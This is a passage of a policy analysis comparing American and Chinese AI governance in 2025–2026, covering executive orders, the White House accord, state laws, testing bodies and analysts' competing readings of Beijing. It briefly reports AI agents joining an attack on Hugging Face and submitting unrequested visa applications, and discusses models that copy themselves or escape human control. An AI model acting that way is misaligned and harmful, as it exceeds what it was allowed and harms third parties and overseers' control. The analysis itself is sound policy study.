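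Trump rescinded the order less than 15 months later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes this as reversing "harmful" policies to increase America's "global AI dominance". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out nearly a hundred federal measures to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. Another order that month was meant to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. It also controls political content, but it applies to the government's own AI, whereas China's rules apply to every public chatbot.

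A new president who drops his predecessor's policy isn't contradicting himself, but the effect on foreign governments is much the same. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the next president revoked the main domestic measure supporting it within his first week in office.

In 2026 Trump partly reversed course. He cancelled the signing of a new order on 21 May because he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. Under the draft, developers would have been asked for 90 days' access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), access is voluntary and lasts up to 30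 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a secret benchmark of hacking skills. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the order says that nothing in its section on these models authorises compulsory licensing.

The White House accord of 29 September covers more dangers. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

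1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. A committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Like the Chinese frameworks, it does not specify a test result that should stop a release. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

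Outsiders will soon be able to check some of it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China's promised supervision system isn't due until 2029. Missing deadlines this close would be embarrassing, but the White House has so far announced no penalty.

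### State laws and the federal campaign against them

The binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. China has no published rule like it.

The federal government has tried to stop other states from following. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and he cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

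The clearest case is Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill requiring developers of models above 10^26 operations to report safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest of them to publish safety plans. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died. Eight months later Jay Clayton, whom Trump had chosen to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

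The administration can answer that it opposes having 50 different sets of state rules, not safety. Technology companies make the same argument, which has some force because a small developer can't easily follow conflicting definitions in every state. The argument would be stronger if Washington had its own rules, but Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December.

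Congress may yet pass the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Such voters could punish a broken promise on AI. Fearon's "tied hands" require that threat of punishment, which China lacks. But many of these voters were probably thinking of electricity bills. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, which favours light regulation, expects the threat of a presidential veto to keep out the stricter proposals.

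### Who tests American models

Unlike its Chinese counterpart, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has staff, test methods and agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. Those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't block a release. According to Asia Society, CAISI's supporters want it to have much more money because it now has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

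Politics has also disrupted CAISI's work. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out the new executive order. In July it still published its joint assessment with Britain of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the pause was either short or incomplete.

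The US government also spends money on testing for catastrophic risks, some of it in classified settings. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment. China may run similar tests, but outsiders would not necessarily know.

The US government has acted forcefully when foreigners are involved. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared that hostile states or criminals would get around the model's safeguards. China's draft export controls follow similar logic. Both governments have been more willing to keep dangerous AI away from foreigners than to limit what their own companies build.

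### What American developers disclosed in 2026

American developers do more voluntary testing than Chinese ones. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese labs have so many obligations to their regulator that they do little beyond them, while American labs had few obligations and put their energy into voluntary tests. Light regulation can't be the whole explanation, since xAI was also lightly regulated and failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

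Testing did not keep American AI agents under control. METR, an independent group that studies AI capabilities, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses set the companies back in a race and are evidence that they were cautious, but they don't show that the US government was.

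American law may do little to address such accidents. A company is normally liable when an employee causes harm at work, but the Cato Institute notes that this rule doesn't cover AI agents, and that existing law probably can't deal with agents a company uses only internally. China's rules on generative AI also exempt internal models. Clayton's statement that "if your product does that, you are responsible" is therefore more an aim than a description of the law.

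Greater disclosure almost certainly makes the American record look worse relative to China's. If developers in each country had 50 serious incidents a year, and the public learned of 60% of the American ones and 4% of the Chinese ones, observers would count 30 American incidents and two Chinese ones. Even if the Chinese companies had five times as many incidents, observers would count only 10 of them. These percentages are made up, but China's reporting rules tend to lower the share that becomes public, because they require companies to tell the authorities but not the public.

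Secrecy can also hurt China's reputation. Without published evidence, outsiders can't see accidents that would widen the apparent gap between China's domestic policy and its statements abroad, or precautions that would narrow it. Nobody outside China can say whether secrecy makes the gap look larger or smaller overall.

### Comparing the two countries' texts

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries' documents cover. In April 2024 they collected 44 government and company texts, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its domestic audience.

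Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate how often they had agreed at first, so readers can't tell how much the results depend on personal judgement.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
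| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; bias; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; models nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial tests; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

Chinese and American texts overlap moderately on dangerous capabilities, but with an important difference in approach. Biden's order called for assessing how much AI would help someone make a weapon beyond what the internet already offers. The closest Chinese test, from CAICT, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Chinese texts also contained much less about models that copy themselves or evade human control.

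Sheehan's tentative explanation was that Americans expect attacks by foreign terrorists, while China's leaders mainly fear other states, above all the United States. Gewirtz disagreed. He thought Chinese officials feared outside enemies as much as anyone but had assumed AI added little to existing weapons, an assumption that may now be changing.

The study's American half is out of date. Federal executive documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85%), and the most important of them, Biden's executive order, has since been repealed. China's voluntary frameworks now cover loss of control in detail. A repeat of the study today might find the two governments closer together, partly because the US government now says less about AI safety.

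### Armies and police

The United States has accepted even fewer limits on autonomous weapons than China has. In October 2026, it voted against treaty negotiations at the United Nations, while China abstained. It is equally hard for outsiders to tell how much control American and Chinese operators keep over their weapons in practice.

American agencies have also secretly watched Americans. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. But Americans can challenge such practices before independent judges. In *Riley v. California*, for example, the Supreme Court unanimously protected mobile phones from searches without a warrant. The Uyghurs whom police flagged in Xinjiang had no comparable protection.

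### The two countries side by side

| Evidence | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Statements abroad | **Said:** keep AI under human control. **Done:** signed broad texts without limits on capability. **Visibility:** good | **Said:** Bletchley's warning in 2023, no to Paris in 2025. **Done:** required reports, then repealed the requirement. **Visibility:** good |
| National policy | **Said:** a supervision system by 2029. **Done:** voluntary frameworks so far. **Visibility:** fair, except for internal orders | **Said:** companies are responsible for safety. **Done:** a voluntary accord and voluntary early access. **Visibility:** good, except for the secret benchmark |
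| Binding rules | **Said:** development and security matter equally. **Done:** compulsory filing, mainly for content and everyday harms. **Visibility:** good for rules, poor for enforcement | **Said:** no "overly burdensome regulation". **Done:** some state laws, which Washington resists. **Visibility:** good, through courts and legislatures |
| Testing bodies | **Said:** give early warning of catastrophic risks. **Done:** capable laboratories without power over releases. **Visibility:** fair | **Said:** evaluate the strongest models. **Done:** an expert centre without power over releases. **Visibility:** fair, but worse since June 2026 |
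| Developers | **Said:** general safety promises. **Done:** few published tests, some new caution. **Visibility:** poor | **Said:** detailed frameworks from the leading companies. **Done:** many tests, serious accidents and some pauses. **Visibility:** fairly good |
| Military AI | **Said:** humans must control weapons. **Done:** abstained on treaty talks. **Visibility:** poor | **Said:** humans must take part in major decisions. **Done:** opposed treaty talks. **Visibility:** poor |
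| Surveillance | **Said:** AI should be centred on people. **Done:** mass monitoring, harshest in Xinjiang. **Visibility:** fair, through tenders and leaks | **Said:** the constitution limits searches. **Done:** secret programmes, with limits from courts. **Visibility:** fair, through lawsuits and leaks |

The two governments are most alike on catastrophic risk, because neither publicly requires developers to pass tests for the worst dangers. Their records differ most on surveillance and on how much outsiders can learn.

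### Does the comparison excuse China?

Washington's failures do not make China's less serious. An open-weight model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if American law is also weak, and nothing American police do makes the camps in Xinjiang more acceptable. Critics of Beijing may object that the comparison lets China off, and it would if the question were who deserves blame.

The comparison changes only how much the gap reveals about Beijing's motives. If governments in an AI race usually avoid binding limits on their own developers, whatever they believe about the danger, then China's failure to impose such limits is weak evidence of insincerity. But China and the United States are too small a sample to establish that pattern. The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models, so a race may explain China's failure without making it unavoidable.

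Comparison with the United States can also count against China. American companies compete at least as hard as Chinese ones, yet they test for biological and cyber risks and publish many of the results. Commercial pressure therefore can't fully excuse Chinese companies that publish almost nothing.

### Can a government that promises little be inconsistent?

Washington's defenders object instead that the Trump administration can't be breaking a promise to put safety first, because it refused to sign in Paris and has said openly that it wants to win. This is correct but incomplete. Repealing Biden's order was consistent with what Trump's officials said abroad, and China makes more promises than the United States, so it has more that it could break.

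But the administration has since made stronger claims. Clayton said in October that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat" and is "requiring" laboratories to address harms. That statement can already fail the test, because a voluntary accord doesn't require laboratories to do anything. A compulsory reporting rule would be the simplest way to make it true.

Consistency is also a poor measure of safety. A government that promised ten safeguards and delivered six would be less consistent than one that promised none and delivered none, but it would protect people better. China's larger promises at least give its scientists and regulators a text to cite when they ask for stricter rules. U.S. federal officials who want stricter rules have had to start again since January 2025.

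## Why Western analysts reach different verdicts

Western analysts of Chinese AI policy read mostly the same documents, yet some find growing alarm about catastrophe in them and others find censorship. This is partly because they are asking different questions. An analyst who asks whether Chinese leaders worry about catastrophic risk can reach a hopeful answer, while one who asks whether any Chinese institution could act on that worry reaches a gloomy one. An American defence planner may care about neither question if Chinese AI threatens the United States anyway.

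### Real concern, weak institutions

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes the best-known case that China's concern is real and growing. In August 2024 he wrote of "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' fear of extreme risks. His case rests largely on the order of events. Eminent Chinese scientists began warning of these risks in about 2020, and the idea then spread to a ministry's ethical norms, to Xi's diplomacy and finally to the party's 2024 clause on AI *anquan*.

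Sheehan cautioned that China had "plenty of other reasons" to attend the Bletchley summit besides concern about AI safety, above all the fear that other countries would write the rules without it. He also thought its leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

By May 2026 he thought AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. But he told ChinaTalk that officials "haven't made up their mind" about it, and people involved in the policy process had told him much the same the previous September. His claim is therefore more about how much attention the government pays to AI safety than about what it intends to do, which makes it easier to defend but less useful for predicting Beijing's actions.

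Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest accept much of this but doubt the institutions. Writing in AI Frontiers in October 2025, they called CnAISDA "potentially a kernel of important things to come", but listed what it lacked. That summer, companies had renewed their domestic safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which signed the first version, did not take part. They concluded that frontier safety was a "secondary priority" to development and growth, and warned readers not to mistake recent progress for a high level of concern. The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Sheehan mostly describes the direction of change, while Elmgren, Singer and Guest mostly describe how far it has gone.

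### Party control and national threat

Alex Colville, then at China Media Project, challenged this optimism in July 2025. He named Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer had relied partly on the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which he took as a sign of "surprising consensus" with American developers.

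Colville looked at what the same companies did at home. Ten of the 17 had contributed to the national standard for generative AI, whose list of risks begins with violations of core socialist values. Sample questions that accompany the standard treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and unfavourable foreign opinion of China as a possible security risk. China Media Project then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's named some but also promoted official initiatives.

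Three chatbots are only an illustration, though Pan and Xu's larger study of political refusals supports the same conclusion. A government that censors AI may still be concerned about its other dangers. But Colville also argues that AI controlled by an authoritarian government that shapes public opinion is itself one of the catastrophic risks that Western safety researchers recognise. By that definition, a Chinese safety rule could add to catastrophic risk even if everybody obeyed it.

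Daniel Remler of CNAS is harsher. He wrote in June 2026 that China's AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. He extends this argument to diplomacy, saying that Beijing prefers the United Nations because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and exclude non-governmental organisations. He also says Beijing leaves "AI safety" undefined abroad to hide what the term means at home.

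As evidence, he cites the rules requiring models to reflect socialist values and TC260's second framework, which lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. That passage of his report is weaker for omitting the same framework's warnings about weapons knowledge and loss of control, because an instrument of political control can also contain real safety measures.

Remler writes mainly about the danger Chinese models pose to Americans. He wants to measure it "in absolute terms", because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better at it. He complains that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all late, and wants one within 72 hours of each release. The July assessment of Kimi K3 came closer to that target, about a week after the model's launch.

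An analyst can accept all this and still favour cooperation. Sheehan also takes Chinese capabilities seriously, and concludes that the United States should help China test its models better. In a July 2026 essay, Sheehan argued that Americans should want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

### Doubtful motives and useful agreements

Alvin Wang Graylin accepts most of the sceptics' view of Beijing but rejects their conclusion. In Asia Society's August 2026 survey of the Shanghai conference, he summarised their case that China's offers require little of it, that its idea of safety centres on controlling information, and that its most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its trade blacklists. He judged this case "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He thinks an agreement is worth having if it improves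 on the present and gives each side a new way to check on the other.

His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions while they remained enemies. For AI, he suggests that the two countries adopt a common vocabulary for incidents, agree on tests that both recognise, and remove a few non-sensitive companies from the blacklists as a trial.

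Sheehan would probably object to the last of these. He thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession won't produce good safety work. Both men have a point. A shared test or reporting format can be useful whatever the motive, since the other side can see whether it works. It is much harder to secure years of good research on controlling AI agents through such a trade, because a government that doesn't want the results can fund mediocre work and present it as cooperation.

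Former officials' memories of the first talks partly support the sceptics' view of China's motives. Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that American officials pushed hard to discuss AI safety and that Beijing at first gave them the "cold shoulder", partly out of anger over export controls. It agreed after realising that there was little downside. Because China had little to lose by agreeing, the 2024 meeting is weak evidence of what its leaders feared.

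Analysts disagree even about the result of that meeting. In its introduction to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment says that earlier dialogues "ended in failure". AI Safety China credits the 2024 talks with leading to a later agreement, presumably the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

Events in September 2026 count against a cruder theory, that Beijing talks about safety to slow its rivals. When Dario Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down, the foreign ministry accused people of fearmongering. A government trying to slow its rivals could have applauded the proposal and urged American companies to go first.

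Chinese commentators make the same accusation against Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that Chinese experts believe the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia was milder, telling The Guardian that China would not accept a slowdown "on American companies' terms", as relayed by the Greek site Enikos. The suspicion has some basis. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on Chinese access to data centres abroad.

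A column in the Jewish World Review concludes that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the harder task is to persuade its officials that "safety" isn't a pretext for holding China back. The point about persuading officials is convincing, but the column is too confident that China takes the risks seriously. Its evidence includes a count of research papers, which reflects the concerns of scientists and not necessarily those of the government.

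### What the word covers

Sheehan and Colville disagree largely over the meaning of *anquan*. Sheehan translates it as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, and takes the plenum clause to refer to large public dangers. Colville interprets the word using the standard that companies must meet, which puts politics first. Both are right about the documents they rely on, but those documents are different.

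A model that censors everything it is required to but explains how to make a pathogen would be a useful test of both accounts, though outsiders haven't seen such a case. If the CAC kept the model off the market because of its pathogen answers, Colville's account would need revision. If the CAC knew about those answers and listed the model anyway, Sheehan's account would be hard to defend.

Developments in late 2026 have supported Sheehan's view of what *anquan* can cover. The CAC's September warnings, TC260's third framework and the draft export controls all treat escape from human control as an *anquan* problem. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Guardian, according to Enikos, that Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. But Colville still better describes what a company has to prove before it launches a chatbot, because the published pass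 marks still do not cover escape from human control.

The older meaning is also still in use. In a recent warning about the misuse of AI, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named political security and ideological stability alongside critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.

### Whether scientists reach the leaders

According to Sheehan, Chinese academics have more influence on AI policy than American ones because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less able or less eager to shape the debate. Several of these academics hold strong views on safety. In 2023 Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote a paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calling on large companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If such academics influence China's leaders, their concern is evidence that the government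 is worried about AI safety too, or at least informed about it.

Some of the scientists' phrases, such as "loss of control", have appeared in Xi's speeches, but a speechwriter can use a phrase without sharing the fears behind it. A decision traceable to the scientists would settle more of the disagreement between the camps if the government gave something up by making it. One example would be a mandatory standard that blocks the release of an AI agent if it fails a test the scientists designed.

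Sheehan's work on unemployment shows how a concern can get further toward becoming policy. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fear of job losses spread over two years from ordinary people to policy experts and, as far as Sheehan can tell, to high-level officials. By October 2026 the State Council had given the provinces its order on jobs. Millions of people could lose their jobs and might protest, which probably does more to make officials act than any adviser does.

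Visitors to the same conference disagreed about this. In Asia Society's survey, Graylin, who spoke to laboratory leaders and people close to regulators, reported little concern about loss of control. Paul Triolo, who wrote about the safety institutes, described a "major evolution" in Chinese thinking. He quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Both reports could be accurate if the institutes have moved faster than the laboratories and the regulators. Within weeks, the CAC's warnings made Graylin's account of the regulators look partly out of date.

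### Indifference, delay or disbelief

China's binding rules still don't require a test for catastrophic risk, and analysts explain this in three ways. Remler's account implies that the party is indifferent, since the rules already do what it wants.

Sheehan sees the gap between China's domestic policy and its statements abroad as a delay. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing handles new technologies in a fixed order, "control, harness, govern". It first secures control of political speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only later deals with the wider harm. For the internet, the control phase ended in about 2014, but the crackdown on technology companies didn't begin until 2020, and the personal data law took effect in 2021. Sheehan dates the control phase for AI from 2021 to 2023. If another six or seven years passed, the main rules on AI's wider dangers would arrive in 2029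 or 2030, around the party's deadline for its supervision system.

The pattern is plausible, but one earlier case is weak evidence for a timeline, and AI is changing much faster than the internet did.

The third explanation is that Chinese leaders have not expected AI to become powerful enough to need such rules. Derek Thompson, who interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), recalls that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", which roughly means convinced that human-level AI is coming and will change everything. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI modestly, as a system "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one goal among several. A government that thinks this way could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still see no urgent need for the rules.

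Anthropic's Mythos model tested that calm. In May, Sheehan had heard conflicting reports about the Chinese bureaucracy's reaction. Some officials saw only another familiar cyber problem, while others seemed "pretty shook". By September, two powerful agencies, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, were publicly warning about such models, which makes it harder to argue that officials are indifferent or don't believe in the danger. The new rules on AI companions and ethics reviews also fit Sheehan's "govern" phase. Still, analysts won't be able to tell delay from indifference until regulators either adopt a binding test for the worst dangers or miss their deadline.

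### How much a speech is worth

Triolo called Xi's remarks in Shanghai "groundbreaking", while Remler regards talk of safety as a mask when "safety" is left undefined. Graylin cares less about the words because he would rely on arrangements both sides can check.

In his July essay, Sheehan advises American officials not to believe their counterparts when they say they take a risk "very seriously". But he thinks a long technical conversation soon reveals whether the other side has worked on a problem. An official can memorise a sentence about loss of control, but it is much harder to explain how a laboratory tests for it, what the test missed last time and who has to fix the fault, unless somebody has done the work. Preparing such answers takes time and expertise, so an opponent learns more from them than from a speech.

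They show competence, though, and a competent government may still decide not to act. Sheehan accepts this and would combine what Americans learn in the talks with an analysis of China's interests. The method also depends on sending Americans who know enough to ask good questions.

The new dialogue between the two governments could show whether China's concern about AI safety has substance. Chinese officials will strengthen the case that it does if they arrive with test methods and results, but they will prove the sceptics right if they bring a list of companies they want off the blacklist. The friendly tone in Shenzhen doesn't settle the question, because the Chinese government had reason to be friendly whatever it thought about AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls".

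### Access and money

Analysts' sources influence their verdicts more visibly than their funding does. Sheehan and Singer talk to people inside the Chinese system, which lets them report doubts that would not appear in any official document. It also means they hear most from Chinese experts who like talking to foreigners about safety. China Media Project points out that two scientists who had co-written a paper with them also contributed to the standard it criticises. These ties give Carnegie's researchers good access, but also a professional interest in keeping up contacts that would suffer if they dismissed the whole effort as censorship.

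Colville's article relies on published texts and chatbots that anyone can question, so readers can check it more easily, but the method will miss whatever officials discuss in private. Remler interviewed dozens of experts and used to lead AI policy in the State Department's technology office. He treats Chinese AI as a security problem because that is his programme's subject.

Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Remler's report. CNAS says it keeps full editorial control. ChinaTalk, which ran a recruitment notice for Coefficient, says the funder also created CSET, whose researchers have studied how governments could make credible promises about AI. Because Coefficient has supported both a warning about Chinese AI and research into how rivals could reassure each other, its funding is a poor predictor of what an analyst will conclude.

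Commercial interests may matter more to the wider debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing to China to Beijing's 2017 development plan. One early contribution was a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the think tank CSIS and Booz Allen, a defence contractor and consultancy. A contractor can expect more business from a government that believes it is in a race. This helps to explain why the argument for a race has had so much publicity, though it doesn't make the belief false.

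### What analysts predicted

Analysts have made enough forecasts by now to check some of them.

| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many observers, 2024: China would create a domestic institute to test frontier models | It got CnAISDA, a network that mainly deals with foreigners |
| Singer, April 2025: regulation would soon follow the Politburo session on AI | New rules on companions and ethics reviews, but no binding test for catastrophic risk |
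| Gewirtz, May 2026: AI companies would eventually face a broad crackdown like the one on internet companies | None so far |
| Sheehan, May 2026: a hotline or another concrete result was unlikely | The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September |
| Kristy Loke, August 2026: Beijing would regulate open models by risk, not ban them all | The October draft offers automatic licences for most open releases and bans a few capabilities |
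| Triolo, August 2026: the September summit would discuss real guardrails for frontier models | A dialogue and a channel, but no announced guardrails |

Loke, a research fellow who also contributed to Asia Society's survey, made the most accurate forecast, though there has been little time to test it. Sheehan was too pessimistic about the channel, unless it turns out to produce nothing of substance. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would convince the other that a runaway agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sheehan had said much the same about a grand bargain, and nothing since then has contradicted either of them.

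The forecast that China would set up a testing institute is the clearest failure. Sheehan hedged it well in 2024, reporting only rumours, warning that agencies were competing for control, and doubting that China would copy the British or American model. Others were less careful, perhaps because Britain and the United States had just founded institutes and a third seemed likely.

Triolo argues in Asia Society's survey that "Where is China's AI Safety Institute?" may have been the wrong question. Beijing often spreads a task among overlapping bodies, as it has done with semiconductors and quantum technology, and its network of laboratories and standards committees can now do much of what a single institute would. This correction is fair, but it only partly defends the forecast. Triolo himself found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab, the most capable of these bodies, can legally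 demand a company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.
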